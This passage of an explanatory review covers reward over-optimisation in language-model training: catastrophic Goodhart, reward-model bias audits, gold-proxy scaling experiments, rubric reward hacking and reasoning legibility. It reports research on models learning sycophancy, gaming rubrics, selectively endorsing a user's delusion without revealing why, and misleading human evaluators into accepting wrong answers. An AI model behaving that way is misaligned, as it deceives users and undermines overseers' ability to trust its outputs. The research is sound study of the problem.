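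The evidence from trained models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that one model became more inclined to please its grader during reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, comparing copies from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one open model, so it limits how far the original finding generalises but does not overturn it.

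### Errors without a practical limit

Because the weight is exponential, a few extreme scores can outweigh all the rest. Suppose every correction scores 1. Of every 100 agreeing answers, 99 score 0 and one scores 3, perhaps because it contains a phrase that the reward model overvalues. At β = 1, training reduces agreement from 30% to 16%. At β = 0.25, training raises it from 30% to 93%, and almost all of the agreeing answers contain the overvalued phrase.

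*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens if such scores have no upper limit. It models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Financial returns roughly fit this definition. A numerical example shows how the KL penalty fails when the error is heavy-tailed.

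Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. If training raises their share to 1% of answers, the average reward rises by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If training instead raises the share of errors above a million to one answer in 100,000, the reward again rises by about 15 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003. No choice of β prevents this, because even larger errors always give the same gain with less divergence. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, and the few new ones score well because of their errors, so average quality is no better than at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. In the closed form, Z is infinite, so the formula has no best trained model to describe.

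If the chance of an error above x is e^(−x) instead, this no longer works. Moving 1% of the answers to errors above 1,000 raises the reward by 10 points but requires a KL divergence of about 10, and getting the same gain from fewer answers with larger errors does not reduce the divergence.

Light tails make the penalty effective if the error is also independent of quality. The weight e^(r/β) then splits into a factor for quality and a factor for error, so quality rises by the same amount as under a perfect reward. Suppose quality and error both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, average quality rises by 2 and average error by 8, so the score rises by five times the real improvement. For quality to rise this way at every β, the error's tail must shrink faster than every exponential, as a normal distribution's does. A tail of e^(−x) counts as light,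 but it makes Z infinite when β is 1 or less.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appear to have light tails. The researchers used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then searched directly for strings with very high scores. A model that used the highest-scoring string in 1% of its answers would gain about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13, which is very little reward for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out rare strings with much higher scores.

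Developers can also remove the problem by capping the reward, as RLVR does automatically. Ordinary errors can still grow under a cap, as they do in the sycophancy example, where all the rewards lie between 0 and 1. The heavy-tail theorem proves that models with high scores, little divergence and no gain in quality exist, but it does not predict what a particular training run will do. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence, which might still improve quality.

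If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, over-optimisation would not occur, but experimenters have measured it in small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so that the answers a reward model overrates tend to be bad ones. They show that even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can do harm. In their example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors only on middling answers, with quality between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers that the model overrates. As the score is pushed higher, average quality levels off at a ceiling instead of increasing without limit. The paper puts that ceiling at 0, but the calculation gives 1, the top of the middling range, which doesn't affect the argument.

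On this evidence, dependence between error and quality explains current failures better than heavy tails do. Dependence is also easier to investigate, because researchers can score answers with and without a suspected fault, but they cannot establish from any practical sample how the most extreme errors behave.

### One score for every complaint

Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, proposes a more general source of error. People dislike answers for different reasons, such as because they are false, slow, badly formatted or unwelcome in admitting doubt. Training combines these reasons into one score, which Parris writes as a weighted sum of separate qualities. Parris hypothesises that the model then cannot tell whether a person disliked an answer because it was false or because it interrupted the conversation, and so learns to avoid visible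 signs of failure, such as expressions of uncertainty, instead of the failures themselves. Parris reports no experiment and offers the hypothesis for others to test.

The starting point is sound, at least where raters record no reasons for their choices. But a single number need not lose anything that training requires because, as Wahi observes, it can represent the correct ordering of answers perfectly. Suppose truth earns 2 points and a smooth conversation earns 1. A truthful answer that interrupts the conversation then scores 2, and a smooth falsehood scores 1. Training favours the truthful answer even with no record of why the other scored lower.

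The claim that the two complaints become indistinguishable is weaker. Raters don't give reasons for their ratings, but the reward model takes the full prompt and answer as input and learns from many thousands of comparisons. Some pairs will differ only in truth and others only in smoothness. With the values above, 88% of raters would choose a true answer over an equally smooth false one, and 73% would choose a smooth answer over an equally true interruption. A reward model can recover both values from these two shares.

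A reward model cannot learn the separate values of truth and smoothness if the two never vary independently in the data. Suppose every correction in the data interrupts the conversation, every false answer is smooth, and 73% of raters prefer the smooth false answers. The ratings show only that smoothness is worth 1 point more than truth. Truth could be worth nothing and smoothness 1 point, or truth 5 points and smoothness 6. Both reward models would fit the data equally well, but when scoring a smooth correction, the first would add nothing for its truth and the second would add 5 points. In this situation, the collapse that Parris describes would be real, and the remedy would be to include smooth corrections in the data.

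The distinction also disappears when neither the rater nor the reward model can recognise the falsehood. A wrong date in an obscure biography looks the same as a right one, whereas "I am not sure" is easy to see and mark down. The reward model could then penalise the admission of uncertainty without penalising the error. More varied comparisons would not help unless someone checked the facts. A reward model may also favour smooth falsehoods because raters do. In that case, it would have correctly learned the rater bias described earlier, and no collapse would have taken place.

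Whether training then suppresses expressions of doubt depends on how they are scored, since a single score can reward a well-judged "I don't know" as easily as punish it. Faults in AI-written software, such as code that hides its own errors and placeholders presented as finished work, partly led Parris to the idea. Parris offers these faults only as motivation and lists other possible causes for them, including the training text and the benchmarks that developers aim at. Parris also predicts that splitting the reward into separate channels would improve calibration without much loss of helpfulness.

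Based on the covariance theorem, researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by comparing the scores of equally accurate answers, in pairs where only one answer admits uncertainty where the evidence is weak. If the admission lowers the score, training will tend to make such admissions rarer. To show that collapse is the cause, researchers would also need to collect the raters' reasons, because if the reward model does not distinguish between the complaints, it will penalise admissions of uncertainty even where raters objected only to something else.

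## What human ratings and reward models pay for

Researchers can test a reward for biases before anyone trains a model on it. They find or write answers that are equally correct but differ in one feature, such as familiarity, length or confidence, and check which ones people prefer or a reward model scores higher. Some biases are consistent across reward models and others are not. Every reward model in one recent audit scored wrong answers lower when they admitted doubt. But several newer reward models favour short answers, reversing the well-known preference for long ones.

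### Familiar text in human ratings

Zhang and colleagues measured typicality bias on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. For each answer they computed ℓ, its average log-probability per token under a base model, and then fitted

P(A gets the higher helpfulness rating) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)))

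This is the Bradley-Terry formula with αℓ in place of the reward. If α were 0, the more familiar answer would win half the time. The fitted α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. With α at 0.57, an answer whose tokens are on average twice as likely as its rival's wins 60% of the time.

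Zhang and colleagues also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, adding the difference in correctness as a second predictor. The estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49. But the gaps in likelihood were about twice as wide in this larger set, so an answer one standard deviation more likely than the other answer in its pair had odds of about 1.8 to 1 of being preferred, compared with 1.4 or 1.5 to 1 in the matched pairs.

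These results show that raters tend to prefer text to which a base model assigns high probability, but not that familiarity is the reason. Base models also assign low probability to garbled sentences and off-topic replies, which raters have good reason to find unhelpful. Answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, relevance or completeness. Length could contribute too, since base models tend to give longer answers a higher probability per token, and raters may find longer answers more helpful. A cleaner test would show raters the same content in a common and an unusual phrasing.

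Zhang and colleagues also tested four more preference datasets with five smaller base models, and found that the preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54 to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings to match on. In one of them, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the choices, so that result is not direct evidence of human taste. The association was generally stronger with larger base models, but these are better at predicting both ordinary phrasing and sensible content, so the pattern is consistent with raters preferring either one.

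Text can also be typical without using the most common words. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. In only 14 categories, the answer models gave most often was also the most common word in general use among the answers given. Asked for a vegetable, the models nearly always answered "carrot", although "potato" is the more common word. An audit based on word frequency would therefore measure something different from one based on a base model's probabilities.

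### Agreement with the user

Evidence that raters reward agreement goes back to Sharma and colleagues (2023). According to Shapira and colleagues, that study found that answers closer to the user's beliefs were more likely to win comparisons, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues also audited three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar in all three models, so a larger reward model did not reduce the problem within that range. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

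In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. The agreeing answer begins "Yes, you're basically right", and the corrective one begins "Actually, the correct answer is No." The agreeing answer is also warmer, so tone may account for part of the gap in scores.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this difficulty by changing the user's message instead of the answers. They audited five reward models: three recent ones from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on a small model called DeBERTa. One of the Skywork models led RewardBench 2, a public benchmark of how reliably reward models score good answers above bad ones. For each reward model, they kept only the questions where it scored the right answer highest. They then added a user suggestion to the prompt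 and rescored the answers.

| Reward model | Favoured the user's answer when it was wrong | Favoured the user's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

A reward model that ignored the suggestion would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. The AllenAI model gives the clearest evidence of bias towards the user's answer. It almost never abandoned the right answer when the user suggested that answer, but it switched to the user's wrong answer on more than half of the questions. DeBERTa's 63% is harder to interpret. It dropped the right answer on 40% of questions even when the user suggested that answer, so its scores may shift with almost any change to the prompt.

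The newer models do better, but even the best of them favoured the user's mistake on about a quarter of the questions it had scored correctly without the user's suggestion. Some reward for agreement is useful because users are often right. Fein and colleagues found that the models' internal signals for useful and harmful agreement overlap.

### Length and layout

Fein and colleagues tested reward models for length bias using school maths problems, whose answers they could check. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. They compared how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, with and without the padding.

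DeBERTa did no better than chance on the unpadded solutions, but usually scored the correct one higher once it was padded, so it was rewarding length. Several newer reward models scored the incorrect solution higher more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, but it is a fault when it outweighs a mathematical error.

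The bias can also appear to change direction with the measure used. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, length and reward had a correlation of 0.61 for DeBERTa and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that Fein and colleagues describe as overcorrected. These positive correlations may arise because longer answers contain more useful material, or because prompts that call for long answers score higher in general.

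Training compares answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts don't matter. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each of several hundred other prompts, the correlation between length and reward within a prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward models. A correlation over a whole dataset can therefore greatly overstate how strongly training would affect length.

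This work has fewer direct tests of layout. Fein and colleagues found that the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice list affected all five reward models, with deviations of 2 to 28% between positions. They also tested whether rewards were higher for the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, they measured how much more probable the answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward.

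The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models. A preference for headings and lists could contribute to these correlations, since both are part of a model's style, but the measure does not separate formatting from wording. It also does not separate style from quality, because an answer that resembles a stronger model's writing may be a better answer.

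### Confidence and doubt

Fein and colleagues tested how admitted doubt affects reward models' scores by writing each answer in two ways. One version began "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model able to do the task should score a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five reward models significantly favoured the plain wrong answer over the hedged wrong one. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it out by an average of 22.6%.

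This comes close to a direct test of Parris's hypothesis, because the two versions give the same answer and only one admits uncertainty. The result supports the prediction that admitting doubt lowers reward. But Fein and colleagues audited reward models, not people, so their experiment cannot show whether the models failed to distinguish hedging from other faults or learned the raters' dislike of hedging.

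The hedge was also the same on every answer, whether the question was easy or hard, so it didn't help the reader decide which answers to doubt. A small penalty for hedging on right answers is therefore defensible. The penalty on wrong answers is harder to defend, because the doubt is warranted there.

Surprisingly, none of these five reward models would have encouraged hedging in this test, although Lambert lists it among the signs of excessive optimisation in early chat models. Their hedging may have come from different reward models, from the example answers the chat models imitated, or from kinds of question that a test on short factual answers does not cover.

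In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They used words instead of a numerical scale because some reward models favoured particular numbers. The favoured label correlated only weakly with whether the reward model had identified the right answer. Of the five models, Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest correlation, at 0.35. The correlation was 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and practically zero for DeBERTa.

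### Answers that divide people

Many prompts have no right answer, so reward models' scores have to be compared with people's opinions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, and 25 separate ratings for each of 750 answers. Most preference datasets have only a few judgements per item, too few to tell a close split from a clear majority. Jiang and colleagues compared the human averages with the scores of six highly ranked reward models and of AI judges (language models that grade answers according to written instructions).

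Over all 500 pairs, the six reward models' score differences had correlations of 0.05 to 0.40 with people's average preferences. The Tülu 3 reward model had the highest correlation, but it fell to 0.21 on the 300 pairs that people found most similar in quality and to 0.17 on the 325 pairs they disagreed about most. When GPT-4o judged overall quality, its correlation fell from 0.24 over all pairs to 0.18 on the similar ones. Jiang and colleagues also derived scores from the probabilities that 56 ordinary language models assigned to the answers. Over all pairs, these scores had correlations of 0.31 to 0.46, all higher than those of five of the six reward models.

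Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models and judges are less well calibrated when answers are similar in quality or people disagree. But the correlation with human ratings would drop somewhat on those pairs even if the scores were no less accurate. Suppose the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers equals the difference between their human ratings plus an error that is typically just as large. The correlation between the two differences is then 0.71. If researchers keep only pairs whose human differences are half as spread out, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the errors are the same size. Pairs that people disagree on have a similar problem, because opposing votes cancel and leave averages close to zero. The low correlations over the full set are therefore stronger evidence of a weakness than the further drop on the selected pairs.

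The concern behind the study is that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, so training overvalues one of them. Correlations cannot show how serious this is, because they do not depend on the scale of the scores, while the loss of variety depends on the size of the score gaps between equally liked answers relative to β.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the earlier paper's evidence that different models give much the same answers. Their objections concern this similarity and its remedy, not the comparison with human ratings.

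### From a biased score to a trained model

A reward model that scores ordinary answers well may still misjudge unusual ones. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading reward models, including the one ranked first on RewardBench 2, can score meaningless text above GPT-5's answers, although they give random text low scores. A language model that starts from fluent prose and is held close to it by a KL penalty is unlikely to produce such text by chance, so the more immediate risk comes from faults already present in its ordinary answers.

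Even for those faults, a bias in the reward may not carry over to the trained model. Suppose a reward model deducts one point for a hedge, and the starting model hedges in 20% of its answers. If hedged and plain answers are otherwise equally good, the optimal model at β = 1 hedges in about 8% of its answers. But if the hedged answers are also more careful and gain one point for that, the two effects cancel and the rate stays at 20%. An audit that holds the content fixed measures only the deduction for the hedge, whereas training responds to the whole score. For the same reason, a feature that doesn't affect the score can become more common if it tends to accompany one that raises it.

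Fein and colleagues did not examine how much the biases they found carry over into trained models, and they name the starting model, training algorithm and sampling method as other possible influences. Shapira and colleagues provide limited evidence on one bias, agreement with the user. As their audit would suggest, a model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often than its SFT counterpart, but this comparison does not show that the reward caused the difference.

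They also point out that deployed systems often use much larger reward models, some of them proprietary. Padding raises the scores given by some public reward models and lowers those given by others, so nobody can infer a proprietary model's biases from those of the public ones.

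## Training experiments in which scores rise and text gets worse

Audits show which answers a reward overvalues. To find out whether training on that reward makes a model's answers worse, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly as the score rises, and human ratings are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human raters.

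### The gold-and-proxy design

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection, and scored its answers with both reward models throughout. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

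Two formulas fitted the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gain in gold score:

best-of-N selection: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

Here a sets the early improvement and b sets how quickly the damage builds up. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-N formula gives a peak gain of 1 at d = 2 and no gain at d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-N selection is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the gain would peak at about 150 draws and disappear at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

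Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

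The KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, as stopping training early would, but did not improve it at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those on which the proxy had learned, not to random errors in its scores.

### Newer reward models and DPO

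In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with open models. The effect was markedly worse when they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among raters. Lambert describes a different check by Anthropic, which split its human preference data in half, fitted a 52-billion-parameter reward model to each half, trained a language model against one and scored the answers with both. This exposes errors specific to one sample of ratings, but it can miss biases common to all the raters because both reward models share them.

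Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that optimisation could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M. Their theory implies that the KL divergence developers allow should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The data do not establish the square-root formula for gold scores, since plain log M fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. Under either formula, each additional comparison raises the highest reachable score by less. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train a language model, so their results do not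 capture effects that arise during training.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can also over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the researchers lowered β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the models moved further from it and their win rate rose, then fell. With a weak penalty, the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so repeated exposure to the same pairs cannot explain the decline. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

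*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar pattern from the development of a released model. When DeepSeek trained against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek had trained the reward model only on non-reasoning questions, so the fall was partly damage to a skill that the reward did not measure. The company limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

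A more capable reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models beat simpler ones on validation tests, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers used the scores to train language models.

### Rubrics

To reward answers to open questions, many developers now use a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, to grade answers to separate benchmark questions. The table gives the stronger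 judge's scores for ordinary rubric training.

| Model size | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

For the largest model in medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at about step 240, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Taking the best of many noisy measurements exaggerates a peak, so the falls of three to five points in medicine are less certain than the falls of 16 to 22 points in science.

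In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak or a strong judge and checked the results with three frontier models. In medicine, of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited since the previous check, the share that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. A typical mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

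The strong judge did not fix the gaps in the rubric. Frontier models grading by the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of medical prompts, but when they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the starting model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. An extra claim could therefore earn reward with little risk of a penalty if it was false. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once and did not vary this balance, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

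Quality can decline without improving first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's reward had almost no correlation with the accuracy of its answers during training. Accuracy on a small test set fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, while the reward rose. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set was 43 percentage points below its starting level, and answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Wahi notes that quality can change in several ways over training, including improving steadily, depending on how the reward's errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours.

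### What a gold score leaves out

A synthetic gold standard cannot reveal a fault that it shares with the proxy. Gao and colleagues' gold model was trained on human ratings. If the raters preferred answers that agreed with the user, false agreement could spread while the proxy and gold scores both rose. The gold curve therefore understates the harm from faults of this kind. Gao and colleagues call the gap between the labels and what people actually want the main limitation of their design.

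The gold model can also overstate the harm, because it may score unusual answers wrongly, and a fall in its score could partly reflect those errors. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the stronger judge would move its curve up or down without changing the curve's shape, but they cannot rule out errors that change as the answers change. Using several judges from different companies, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, reduces this risk but does not remove errors that all the judges share.

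A single gold score also does not identify whether an answer has become false, padded or meaningless.

### When the text stops working as language

In some early experiments, training damaged the language itself. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two agents to bargain over books, hats and balls. The agents first imitated human dialogues, then practised against each other, rewarded only for the items they won. When both agents kept learning, their messages drifted away from human English. Lewis and colleagues avoided this by freezing one of the agents and mixing further imitation into the training.

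Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela found the same effect, known as language drift, in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The reward measured only the German, which improved while the English became a worse translation of the French. Rewarding fluent English helped preserve the grammar, but words could still change their meaning, so Lee, Cho and Kiela also tied the English to images of what it described.

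In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher trained a model on ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one. Training on ROUGE alone produced higher scores than ordinary training, but people found the summaries much harder to read. Combining the two kinds of training gave the most readable summaries. In all three experiments, the models kept using ordinary language only where something in the training rewarded it.

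### Longer answers

RLHF on modern chat models rarely damages grammar, but it has often made answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) examined how much of the improvement in reward came from this added length. If average reward rises by 1 point overall but by only 0.2 points among answers of similar length, then 80% of the gain came from length. Across three datasets, RLHF relied on length to a surprising extent. Even training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT model. The result casts doubt on the evaluations as well as the training, because a judge that prefers longer answers will score them higher even when the content is no better.

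Developers have since tried to remove the effect. DeepSeek matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the 66,000 pairs used to train its helpfulness reward model. According to Lambert, the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval and WildBench began correcting for length after models had exploited them. The audits showed that some newer reward models even favour short answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers became much longer during rubric training and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. The added text was often new material, so a penalty for repetition would not catch it.

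### Reasoning text trained only on answers

Extra length can be useful. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, rewarding only correct final answers and the required layout. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the model's reasoning before each answer grew much longer. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But the reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

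Little in the training kept this text close to ordinary language. The KL penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the penalty's reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. The penalty therefore limited how fast the text could change but did not pull it back towards the base model's text.

For the final R1 model, DeepSeek began with thousands of conversational examples of reasoning and added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the target language. It tested this reward separately on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more during training. Adding it kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. Because only the reward differed, the experiment shows that it prevented the mixing, but not that the text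 made more sense, since nonsense written entirely in the target language would also receive the full reward.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants still found R1's reasoning harder to understand and less predictable than summaries of it, explanations written afterwards or correct reasoning generated by an algorithm. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that it also took more mental effort to follow. Neither comparison included reasoning from before reinforcement learning, so they do not show that the reward made the text hard to read.

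Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured the legibility of reasoning by how much it helps a weaker model. They gave small models longer and longer opening parts of a correct piece of reasoning and recorded whether the models could reach the right answer from each. Reasoning that skips steps helps less, even if it is short and clear. They tested about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions.

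More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39, and length did not explain this. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy but ranked 11th for usefulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, and R1 was near the top on both, which weakens the paper's claim that the best-performing models rank lowest. The correlation is also weak evidence about the effect of reward training, because it is based on only 12 models, all trained differently.

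### Does private working need to be readable?

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of whether a model could reason in any language, or in code, and translate the result for the user. DeepSeek already separates reasoning from the answer to some extent. Its helpfulness reward is based only on the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, although its safety reward covers both. Leaving the reasoning unreadable is reasonable where a user can check the answer independently, for instance by running tests on a program. Making the reasoning more consistent slightly reduced coding performance, and the user may never need to read it.

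The argument is weaker when nobody can check the answer directly, because the reasoning may then be the best evidence that the answer is correct. Roytburg and colleagues found that their measure of usefulness somewhat predicted how well weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but was less predictive for factual questions. Translating the reasoning would not help with steps the model never wrote down.

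Even fluent reasoning can omit the real basis for an answer. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) trained a model with deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, the model earned reward for endorsing a user's delusion only if notes on earlier conversations showed that the user trusted AI. It learned to treat trusting and sceptical users differently, but its reasoning rarely explained why. They chose tricks that a model can carry out without written reasoning, so the model may have to reveal more on harder tasks.

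Outsiders cannot yet run the same tests on the leading proprietary models. Roytburg and colleagues excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. A readable summary does not show whether the original reasoning was readable or supported the answer.

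## Training experiments on truthfulness and confidence

Some researchers test whether training makes answers less true by training models on questions with known answers or giving them facts to report. They can then check whether the trained model is right more often, whether its claims match the facts it was given, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Few of these experiments change only the reward, and the best-known one had a seriously flawed setup.

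### Persuading people that wrong answers are right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks to test whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem (34 on average).

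Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned two small models on example answers, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. For the reading task they used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained to imitate people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' replies.

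For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge model answers from before and after reinforcement learning, using 250 questions per task. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew which model had produced an answer.

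| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it does not depend on which version made more mistakes. In the first setting, evaluators did worse than a coin toss would have. The evaluators had not become careless, since readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

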